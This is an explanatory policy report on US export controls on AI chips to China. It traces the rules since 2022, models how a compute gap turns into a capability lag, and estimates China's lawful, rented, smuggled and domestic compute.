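# Do chip export controls stop Chinese developers from matching frontier AI models?

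## What the controls restrict and what they are meant to prevent

United States export controls on artificial intelligence (AI) chips require a government licence to sell or transfer certain chips to Chinese companies. Since November 2026, they have also required a licence to rent those companies large amounts of computing power from such chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. It issued the first in October 2022 and has revised them repeatedly since. Their declared purpose is largely military, but much of the public argument is about whether they keep Chinese developers from building models as good as the best American ones.

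### Four steps from a leader's model to a follower's

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that anyone has reached at a given date. What it can do tends to spread to other developers in four steps:

1. A leading developer trains a model that reaches a new level of capability.
2. Knowledge of how to get there leaves the company. Researchers publish methods, employees change jobs, and customers collect the model's answers, on which a rival can train a model of its own (distillation).
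3. A follower, meaning a developer that reaches the capability after another has shown it, combines this knowledge with enough computing power to build a comparable model.
4. The follower may publish the model's parameters, the numbers that training has set, so that anyone can download and run it. It is then an open-weight model.

Chip controls act directly only on the third step. They do not limit what the leader builds or stop a Chinese engineer from reading a research paper. Once a follower has released its model's parameters, copying the file takes no special hardware, and a company in France can run the model on chips it bought freely. The controls can affect the fourth step only indirectly, by leaving the follower with a weaker model to release, a later release, or nothing to release at all.

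BIS once addressed the second step in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which restricted Chinese access to the parameters of the most advanced closed American models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The rule would have covered the models themselves, but not published methods or the models' answers. Two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it removed the control on parameters, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

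### What an AI chip does

Nearly all the computation in an AI model is multiplication and addition. During training, the model predicts a piece of text, and a program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. This is repeated over trillions of words. A developer's compute is the amount of this arithmetic it can do, and the compute for a single training run is measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each performed a thousand trillion operations a second would complete about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a hundred days if they were never idle. In practice they sit idle a good deal of the time, because each chip does only part of the work and must keep exchanging results with the others. Training speed therefore depends on the links between chips as well as on how fast each chip does arithmetic.

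A finished model's parameters stay fixed when people use it. The model writes its answer one piece at a time, and the chip has to read the parameters from memory again for every piece. Memory speed therefore often limits how fast the model can answer, and a chip with modest arithmetic speed can do well. Training and use overlap, because developers now also train models by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding the good attempts, so a training run includes a lot of the same work as ordinary use.

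Arithmetic, links and memory are also what US rules have measured, in different combinations at different times. The rules measure arithmetic by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 300 × 16 = 4,800.

### The rules since 2022

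The first rule, issued in October 2022, set the threshold at a score of 4,800 and applied only to chips that also had fast links. It blocked the A100 and the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chips at the time. It also restricted the machines China could use to make such chips itself. Companies in Taiwan manufacture many of these chips, but the legal commentary *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability* points out that high-end chips made anywhere have some connection to the United States. BIS used that connection to extend its rules to foreign factories.

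Nvidia then designed two chips that it could legally sell to China, the A800 and the H800, whose chip-to-chip links ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of the originals' 600. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for links, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, BIS had concluded that these redesigned chips were nearly as good for training as the originals. CSET suggests BIS also worried that a developer could buy more of a weaker chip. Lowering the threshold from 4,800 to 1,600 for all chips would have restricted gaming cards and discontinued products, so BIS added a measure of how modern a chip is, called performance density, which is its score divided by its area in square millimetres. Since then a data centre chip has needed a full licence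 if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 and has a density of at least 5.92. To keep a chip that scores just below 4,800 under the density limit, a designer must spread it over about 810 square millimetres of silicon, and the seller must still notify the government before shipping it to China.

The same package required a licence for sales to any company headquartered in China, even if the buyer was a subsidiary in another country. It did not restrict renting, so a Chinese company that could not buy H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence could still rent time on another company's chips.

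Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was below the new limits. It was a version of the H100 with fast memory but fewer processing cores. The Congressional Research Service describes it as optimised for running models. In December 2024 BIS restricted fast memory as a separate product, which affects Nvidia less than Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, who need the memory for their own AI chips.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 partners could buy chips freely, most other countries could buy up to an allocation or through approved data centres, and China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. The rule would also have limited Chinese use of foreign cloud services. The Trump administration announced its end on 13 May 2025 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era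 Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), objecting that the rule created paperwork and insulted dozens of countries in the middle tier. No formal repeal followed for eighteen months, during which exporters were unsure which older duties still applied.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China, which stopped sales. In July Nvidia's chief executive announced that deliveries would resume (Caixin Global, 2025), and in August BIS approved sales on the condition that the US government receive 15% of the proceeds. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025), David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, called the H20 a heavily deprecated chip and its release part of a trade negotiation. The Republican chairman of the House committee on China had strongly supported the April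 restriction.

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes as the company's second-best AI chip. The regulation followed on 15 January 2026. Exporters still need a licence, but under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now judge applications case by case, without a presumption of denial, if the chips have a performance score below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer as a result, ship to China no more than half of what it ships to US customers, and have the chips tested by an independent American laboratory.

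Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and put a 25% tariff on the chips passing through the United States. Beijing then restricted imports because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. In early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without Chinese approval, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November, Nvidia disclosed that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips and had no current plans to resume. Some of China's chip shortage at the end of 2026 therefore results from Beijing's import restrictions, which makes it harder to tell how much the US rules caused.

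On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary still needs a licence under the 2023 requirement. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits*, some exporters had apparently taken the non-enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule as a wider relaxation of the controls.

In November 2026, BIS restricted remote access, the renting of time on chips in someone else's data centre, three years after CSET pointed out this gap in the controls. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence for chips they know will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that rents out more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

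### What officials said the rules were for

Three weeks before the first rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had long been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in the most advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

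The rule's official justification was narrower. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), cited weapons of mass destruction, autonomous military systems, faster military decisions and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. The bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) added electronic warfare and signals intelligence. CSET quotes BIS as also being concerned by then about chips that could train the frontier models with the greatest potential for warfare.

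Under President Trump, the stated goal has been American leadership in AI, partly through exports to friendly countries. Officials have continued to withhold the best chips from China. White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios insisted on this in August 2025 while defending the sale of the H20, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Still Planning to Deny China Highest-End Chip Tech* (2025). The conditions in the January 2026 rule are meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, a much more modest goal than Sullivan's. The declared purpose of the remote access rule is to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

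The limits in the rules have shifted in the same way. If the limit stays at 4,800 while chips improve, the gap between what China may buy and what everyone else may buy widens with every new generation. A limit of 21,000, set just high enough to allow the second-best chip, looks more like the sliding scale that Sullivan wanted to abandon. Whether it becomes one depends on whether BIS raises it again when better chips arrive.

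Each of these aims differs somewhat from stopping Chinese developers from matching frontier models. A model well behind the frontier might meet an army's needs, and a company might match the frontier without any army benefiting. But the controls are supposed to serve the military aims by restricting the training of large models, so it makes sense to ask whether they restrict it at all.

### Two arguments

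The case that the controls work rests on three premises:

1. Matching a frontier model takes an amount of compute that only the controlled chips supply in quantity.
2. The controls do limit how much of that compute Chinese developers can buy or rent.
3. Borrowed knowledge, whether from published methods or from distillation, cannot make up for the shortage.

If all three hold, Chinese developers fail to match frontier models, or match them later than they otherwise would have.

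Each premise can fail separately. The claim about controlled chips would be false if Huawei and others made enough good chips. Much of the history of the rules involves ways around the supply limit, including chips built to fall just under the threshold, foreign subsidiaries, and rented machines. The Congressional Research Service notes that rules take a long time to draft, so buyers who expect one can also stockpile chips. The premise about borrowed knowledge is different because chip rules cannot affect whether it is true.

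The answer also depends on whether "matching" a frontier model means reaching its level of capability at the same time or later. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls each year as methods and data improve, which researchers call algorithmic progress. A developer with too few chips to match this year's best model this year may well match it later. It is therefore much easier to defend the claim that the controls delay Chinese developers than the claim that they stop them permanently.

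The case that the controls backfire also has three premises:

1. Scarcity causes gains in efficiency that would not otherwise have come.
2. These gains offset the shortage.
3. Their inventors publish them, so everyone needs less compute.

The opening premise describes what economists call induced innovation, which is innovation aimed at saving an input that has become scarce or costly. The premise depends mostly on the claim that these innovations "would not otherwise have come." American developers also have strong reasons to save compute, because they spend enormous sums on it. A clever method from a Chinese laboratory is therefore evidence for the premise only if it would not have appeared about as soon with abundant compute.

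Offsetting the shortage is also hard. Building a model depends on effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute needs methods ten times as efficient to match the leader in the same year. Published research helps a follower reach an earlier frontier with less compute, but it helps less with keeping up as the frontier advances, because the leader can use the same discoveries.

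One premise could therefore be true without the other. Scarcity could produce real and widely copied savings that are still too small to close the gap. Chinese developers would then remain behind while developers everywhere else found it cheaper to follow, and both camps would have some evidence for their view.

Critics made a different argument in 2022 for why the controls would backfire. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, sets it out. Chinese chip designers could not win customers because Nvidia's products were better, and could not improve their own products without customers. Barring Nvidia would give them the revenue they lacked. This argument is about who makes the chips, and it does not depend on models becoming more efficient. If it is right, it undermines the claim that only controlled chips supply compute in quantity. The usual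 reply is that Beijing would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway, since the Congressional Research Service dates the plan for a world-leading Chinese chip industry to 2014.

### Prevention, fixed delay and growing delay

The claim that the controls "break" the path from a leader's model to a follower's could mean three things, each implying a different lag. The lag is the time between the first model reaching a given level of capability and the follower's first model reaching it.

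- **Prevention.** At some level the follower stops. It never gets there while the controls last, and the lag has no end.
- **A fixed delay.** The follower reaches every level, always about the same time after the leader. If the lag was eight months in 2024, it is still eight months in 2028.
- **A growing delay.** The follower reaches every level, but each takes longer than the one before: six months behind, then ten, then sixteen.

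A developer following the leaders would trail them somewhat even with all the chips it wanted. The effect of the controls is the difference between the actual lag and the lag that would exist without them, but researchers can measure only the actual lag. A steady lag of eight months would be equally consistent with controls that add six months and controls that add none.

The official aims call for different outcomes. If officials are worried about a particular AI ability, such as competent help with designing a weapon, only prevention removes the worry, because a fixed or growing delay only postpones the date when Chinese developers have that ability. A fixed delay may be enough to keep an edge over a rival, provided it is long enough to be useful. Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead is closest to a growing delay, but he was talking about chips, and a widening gap in chips need not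 produce a widening gap in models.

Whether the delay is fixed or growing matters more when Chinese developers release their models openly. With a fixed delay, a capability that appears in a closed American model can still become available to the public as a free download after a predictable period, which is the time governments and companies have to prepare. A growing delay gives them more time to prepare for each new level of capability, although the public can still download it eventually.

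## How a shortage of computing power becomes a delay in capability

The case for the controls starts from the premise that matching a frontier model takes a lot of compute. But developers use compute for several purposes, and a follower can save far more compute on some than on others.

### What developers use compute for

A developer divides its chips among four jobs:

- **Experiments.** Researchers train many models to find out which ideas work, produce artificial training data, and build models that the company never releases.
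- **The final training run.** This run produces the model that the company does release.
- **Reinforcement learning.** This is training by rewarded attempts at problems, which estimates usually count as part of the final run.
- **Serving users.** The finished model answers customers' requests.

Experiments take most of the compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing power, used figures OpenAI had shown to investors to estimate the company's compute spending in 2024. It estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development and $1.8 billion on serving users. Only about $500 million of the research and development spending went to the final training runs of released models, so roughly two-thirds of the total went to experiments and other research. The figures rely on projections for the last quarter of 2024, and OpenAI's budget has since grown,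 with commitments for 2026 that Epoch AI puts at about $50 billion.

Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at both. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Experiments probably make up a somewhat smaller share of computation than of spending, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

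In principle, a follower could skip most of the experiments because the leader has already found out what works. A company that knew exactly what to do could have paid for all of 2024's final runs with a tenth of OpenAI's research budget for that year. In practice, followers still experiment a lot. MiniMax got about 2.4 times as much final training per dollar of research spending as OpenAI did, but Z.ai got only 1.3 times as much, and MiniMax's figure drops to about that level if its video models are left out. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to draw conclusions from.

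Serving users is the easiest use of computing power to cut. A follower needs few chips for it if it has few customers, or if it releases its model's parameters so that other companies can run the model on their own hardware. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, is harder to avoid. Training on a stronger model's answers can replace some of it, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's view that a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to reason well across many kinds of task. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute reinforcement learning takes now. Epoch AI assumed that for OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, it took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the underlying model.

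A follower must still do the rest of the final training run. The amount of compute this takes depends on when the follower does it.

### From a compute gap to a lag

A simple model shows how a shortage of compute turns into a delay. It uses five quantities:

- **R** is the compute gap between the two developers' training runs. If the leader uses ten times as much compute, R = 10.
- **g** is the yearly growth of compute, expressed as a natural logarithm. If compute grows fivefold a year, g = ln 5 ≈ 1.61.
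- **a** is the yearly rate of algorithmic progress on the same scale. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls to a third each year, a = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.
- **d** is the time, in years, before the follower learns the leader's methods.
- **k** is any gain in efficiency that only the follower enjoys, for example from training on the leader's outputs.

Suppose for now that the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's, so that R stays the same. With the rates above, each developer's effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so on a logarithmic scale both developers advance by g + a ≈ 2.71 a year. On any given date the follower trails by ln R because it has less compute, and by a further a·d because its methods are out of date. Its private gain wins back ln k. The lag is the time it takes to cover the remaining distance:

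**lag = [ln(R/k) + a·d] / (g + a)**

With a tenfold gap in computing power, a three-month delay in learning the leader's methods, and no private gain, the follower's lag is (2.30 + 0.27) / 2.71 ≈ 0.95 years, or about 11 months. With a threefold private gain, the lag falls to about 6.5 months.

Doubling the compute gap adds only about three months to the delay, whether the gap goes from 5 to 10 or from 50 to 100, because the formula uses the logarithm of R. The controls must widen the gap by about 25% for each additional month of delay.

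If the leader hid its methods for six months instead of three, the follower's lag would grow by only a little more than a month, because part of the frontier's advance comes from compute and the follower's compute is growing too. A follower with as much compute as the leader would still trail by about five weeks.

The gain k is hard to achieve because it must not help the leader, and published methods help both sides. Distillation is the best candidate for a one-sided gain. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that it could shrink a tenfold gap by a factor of several without closing it.

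The premise therefore holds only for a developer that wants to match each new frontier model as soon as it appears. A developer willing to wait can match the same model with less compute, because the amount needed keeps falling.

The model also helps estimate the effect of the controls, which is the difference between the actual lag and the lag there would have been without them, which nobody can observe. American companies would probably have more compute than Chinese ones even without controls, because they have more money to spend on it. Suppose the gap would have been threefold and the controls made it tenfold. The controls would then have added ln(10/3) / 2.71 ≈ 0.44 years, or a little over five months, to a lag that now totals 11 months. This assumes that the controls leave k and d unchanged, which would be wrong if scarcity makes Chinese developers more inventive.

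### Constant and widening gaps

If the ratio between the leader's and the follower's compute stays constant, so does the delay. A follower that is 11 months behind in 2026 will still be 11 months behind in 2030, however strict the rules appear. But to keep that ratio constant, the follower has to multiply its compute by five every year.

If the follower's compute is frozen instead, it can advance only through better methods. If it starts with a tenth of the leader's compute, it needs ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years of algorithmic progress, plus the three months it takes to learn the methods, so it reaches today's frontier in about 2 years and 4 months. It would reach next year's frontier almost four years after the leader, and each further year of progress at the frontier would add about another year and a half to the lag.

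Reality probably falls in between. If the follower's compute grew threefold a year while the leader's grew fivefold, the lag would start at about 14 months and lengthen by almost three months for every year that the frontier advanced. Controls produce a growing delay only if they slow the growth of the follower's compute, since a one-time cut produces a fixed delay.

Rhodium Group's research note *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) estimates that robust enforcement would double the compute gap between the two countries in 2027, from sixfold to twelvefold. If the gap between training runs also doubled and stayed there, the formula would add about three months to the delay.

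### The growth rates in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026, still puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at five times a year. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI expected this to be a pause in the trend. Growth may also slow, because the total power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. If both developers' training runs grew at that rate, a tenfold gap in compute would mean a lag of about 15 months.

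The threefold figure for algorithms now looks low. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covered only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) was about sixfold. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher who worked on these estimates, reviewed the literature for Epoch AI's newsletter. His best guess for all stages of training was tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold.

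Reworking the model with these rates, and keeping the tenfold gap, the three-month delay and k = 1, gives the following:

| Yearly algorithmic progress | Lag if the gap stays constant | Time to reach today's frontier if the follower's compute is frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 13 months | 3 years 7 months |
| 3× | 11 months | 2 years 4 months |
| 10× | 9 months | 1 year 3 months |
| 50× | 7 months | 10 months |

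If the gap in computing power stays constant, the lag hardly depends on the disputed figure, remaining between 7 and 13 months across Ho's whole interval. At his best guess, a threefold private gain would cut the lag to about five and a half months. The outlook is far less certain for a follower whose computing power is frozen, and so is any claim that a freeze would keep Chinese developers from a particular capability for years.

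Another check avoids estimates of algorithmic progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmark scores into one number per model, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) compared models' scores with their training compute and found that models trained with ten times as much compute tend to score about 15 points higher. At its current rate, the frontier gains 15 points in about 13 months. The formula gives 10 months for the compute gap alone, so the two estimates roughly agree.

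These figures do not agree perfectly. If compute grew fivefold and algorithms improved tenfold every year, the same slope would imply a rise of about 25 points a year, much more than Epoch AI observes. At least one of the three figures must be inaccurate. It is plausibly the slope, because models with more compute also tend to be newer and use better methods.

Algorithmic progress may be faster for a developer that is catching up than for one at the frontier. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. The median result was 16-fold a year, and Aaron Scher of the research institute MIRI, who wrote the article, expects about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. In the discussion below the article, Scher responded to the concern that a few unusually inefficient models, such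 as xAI's Grok, were driving the result. He said that capability levels without those models also showed declines of 16-fold or more. Where the cheaper models learned from the outputs of stronger ones, some of the measured progress is the follower's private gain k, so there is a risk of counting it twice.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found evidence against this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They tried to find out what made language models an estimated 22,000 or so times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In one set of experiments, they removed individual improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, all the improvements they tested reduced the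 compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. LSTMs were the standard network design for language before 2017; transformers replaced them and underlie today's language models. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of accuracy to 29-fold at a higher one that took more compute to reach. Extrapolating to the large training runs of 2023, they estimate that the move from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of about 350. Changing how developers divide compute between model size and training data, which also helps more at large scale, cut it by another factor of 3.7. These two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

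Some of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from buying more chips, and this affects how far a follower lags. A developer that kept the same transformer design and only made its training runs bigger would seem to improve its methods by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. A follower whose computing power stays fixed gets none of this apparent progress.

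Cunningham and colleagues summarise the findings as progress of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. At 1.5-fold, the lag from a constant tenfold gap in computing power rises to about 14 months. A follower whose computing power is frozen would need almost six years to reach today's frontier, instead of two years and four months. If all progress depended on scale, that follower would never reach it. This is the only case in this model where a shortage of chips prevents a follower from catching up rather than delaying it.

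Scale also affects who can discover new methods. A technique that helps only in large runs may look mediocre in a small experiment, so a developer with few chips could easily discard it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute hinder both the discovery and the use of such methods. This makes the leader's knowledge more valuable to a follower, which doesn't need to run the test itself once a large developer has shown that a method works at scale.

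The evidence is thin, however. The largest transformer in these scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and Ho, in his review for Epoch AI, criticizes the extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also did not test better training data, which Ho suspects is behind much of recent progress. He notes that models improved considerably in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, and better data explains that more easily than scale does. *Algorithmic progress in language models* looked for the same effect in a statistical analysis of published models and found it negligible, though such an analysis may have too little data to detect it.

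Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because their employers kept buying more chips and had little use for other methods. A developer that expected to stay short of compute would have reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as university researchers already do to some extent. If such methods exist, past progress is a poor guide to what a developer under export controls could achieve.

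### AI that speeds up AI research

The model also assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate for both developers. That may stop being true as AI takes over more of the research, because a company with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. If this leads to better methods, the company can use them to build better AI researchers, which find still better methods, and its compute advantage compounds. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement.

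Rhodium Group describes a debate between two camps over what the loop means for export controls. One camp, made up of the AI developer Anthropic and many advocates of strict controls, expects AI that can build its own successors within months and thinks the leader may gain a decisive advantage from it. They believe the United States has a short period in which its compute lead matters most, and that any delay in tightening the rules risks wasting it. They also argue that if the technology is dangerous enough that American developers should slow down, the United States can safely do so only if China slows down as well.

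The other camp includes Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026. Its members regard recursive self-improvement as one more step in the normal development of AI, with gradual effects. On this view, tighter controls would gain little, push China to make its own chips faster, and end the chance to keep it dependent on American ones. Both camps have commercial interests in the outcome, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia would like to sell them chips. Rhodium Group accuses each side of giving too little weight to the drawbacks of the policy it prefers.

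In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast. The gain in speed is smaller than the compute advantage because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Parrack uses the estimate to argue against rushing, since the United States could use some of its compute for safety and still keep up.

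In the model, the effect of a speed advantage of 1.9 depends heavily on whether the leader's methods leak. If they do not, the follower has to discover everything itself. Assuming the leader's methods improve threefold a year, the follower's then improve about 1.8-fold. The lag grows by nearly three months for every year the frontier advances, even though the compute gap stays the same. Supporters of strict controls have this compounding in mind.

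Suppose AI raised algorithmic progress at the frontier from threefold to a hundredfold a year, while the follower still learned everything after three months and the compute gap stayed at tenfold. The lag would fall from 11 months to less than 7. But the leader would be further ahead on any given day, with about 32 times the follower's effective compute instead of 13 times, because three months would contain much more progress. The lag in months would then be a misleading guide to the balance of power. It would also matter much more whether American companies can keep secrets, and Parrack warns that they are not on course to protect themselves against theft by a state.

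Current evidence suggests that the loop is real but does not yet sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more chips or staff if each additional ECI point made research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the figure since early 2025 is about 9%, based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. They think the engineers probably overestimated the gain, which would make the true figure lower, but they also think it is rising.

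Extra chips may also produce less research than the compounding argument requires. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment by the evaluation group METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements quickly, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while spending on human researchers kept producing results. If that holds more widely, a company that can run ten times as many agents gains little from the extra ones. Extra chips are more useful for experiments, because when AI produces ideas faster than a company can test them, the developer with more compute can test more of them. This testing bottleneck makes a runaway acceleration less likely, but it would also make a lead in chips more valuable.

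## How much computing power Chinese developers have despite the controls

A lag of the kind worked out above depends on a compute gap, and the controls contribute to that gap only to the extent that they limit how much compute Chinese developers can buy or rent. That they do limit it is the second premise of the case for the controls. Chinese developers have four sources of compute: Nvidia chips they bought lawfully, smuggled Nvidia chips, chips they rent in foreign data centres, and chips made in China.

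To add these up, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses a common unit, the H100-equivalent. It compares a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations with that of Nvidia's H100, so a chip half as fast counts as half an H100. The unit is a reasonable guide to training but a poor guide to how well a chip runs models for users, because it leaves out memory and the links between chips.

*Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the best overall estimate. It puts smuggled chips at 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, or roughly a third of China's total compute, which makes the total about 2 million. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped the same amount of computing power in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. Chinese developers are clearly short of compute by American standards. It is harder to say how much of the shortage comes from the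 controls, and the answer differs for each of the four sources.

### Chips bought lawfully

Nvidia's legal sales to China have come in bursts, because a chip designed to comply with one rule usually failed to comply with the next. The H800 was available for about a year. It had slower links between chips than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so each one counts as a full H100-equivalent. The H20 performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, 15% of the H100's rate, but it reads its memory slightly faster. A hundred thousand H20s therefore add 15,000 H100-equivalents to the total, although they may run models for users about as well as a hundred thousand H100s when memory speed is the limit.

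Epoch AI found evidence of nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, which it puts at about a quarter of what China obtained from lawful purchases and its own factories combined. That implies those two sources supplied roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents through 2025.

The H20 has needed a licence since April 2025, and the US government approved only limited quantities, according to the think tank IFP. IFP also analysed a proposal to sell China the B30A and concluded that the sales would have given Chinese developers AI supercomputers as powerful as American ones at a similar cost. The B30A is more than 12 times as powerful as the H20, which implies a score above 28,000 on the US performance scale, over the limit of 21,000 that BIS set in January 2026 for case-by-case review.

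The H200 is under that limit. It computes as fast as the H100 and has more and faster memory, so the H200s waiting in Hong Kong in early November amounted to about 600,000 H100-equivalents. The Chinese government, not the US government, kept them out. They would have added almost a third to the stock China had at the end of 2025.

Other chip purchases fall between lawful trade and smuggling. For about a year after BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, Chinese companies may have been able to buy chips through foreign subsidiaries without a licence. According to *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026), a source in the chip supply chain told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips moved this way. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS said that buyers had needed a licence all along, but it did not require data centres to stop using the chips they already had. If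 the source is right, the number of these chips is comparable to the number smuggled, and a count of chips inside China does not include them because they are located abroad.

### Smuggled chips

The largest estimate of smuggling comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) repeats the firm's finding that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Gigawatts measure electrical power, so the number of chips depends on the model. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million of them. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, does more arithmetic per watt, so if all the chips were Blackwells, their computing power would be closer to that of 1.7 million H100s.

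SemiAnalysis gets this figure by comparing the number of AI chips that leave the countries where they are made with the number installed in data centres outside China. The first number is consistently much larger. A data centre that the firm missed would look the same as a smuggled shipment, so the figure's accuracy depends on how complete the firm's survey of data centres is. Most of that survey is private and sold to subscribers.

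The public evidence is trade statistics. China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan's customs service records where a shipment goes next, while China's records where the goods were made. So if a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan.

A mismatch like this shows that goods took an indirect route, but not that they were AI chips, because the same customs code covers ordinary servers, which need no licence. Nanos and colleagues try to separate the two by price. The trade through Indonesia and Malaysia averages $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, a price they think only AI hardware can explain. The average rose sharply in 2026 and now exceeds the American average. They estimate this trade at no less than about $11 billion in 2026.

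The price test is a good one, but it does not distinguish smuggled servers from licensed ones, and the United States was licensing H200s for much of 2026. The public figures also cover only part of the 1.5 gigawatts. If a server with eight chips costs $400,000, $11 billion buys about 220,000 chips, which would use between 0.3 and 0.45 gigawatts. The rest has to come from earlier years or from routes these statistics miss. Nanos and colleagues think the largest source is re-export from the United States, but they publish no figures for it.

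CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known smuggling cases and estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It calculated that the median would be about 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year, but only 6% of the capacity for running models. The second share is probably lower because China also lawfully bought H20 chips, whose fast memory added more to its capacity for running models than to its training capacity.

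Wu and Olcott (2025) found that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia processors reached China in the three months after the April 2025 restrictions, and that the Blackwell B200 was the most sought-after. Their report, *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, draws on dozens of sales contracts, company filings and interviews.

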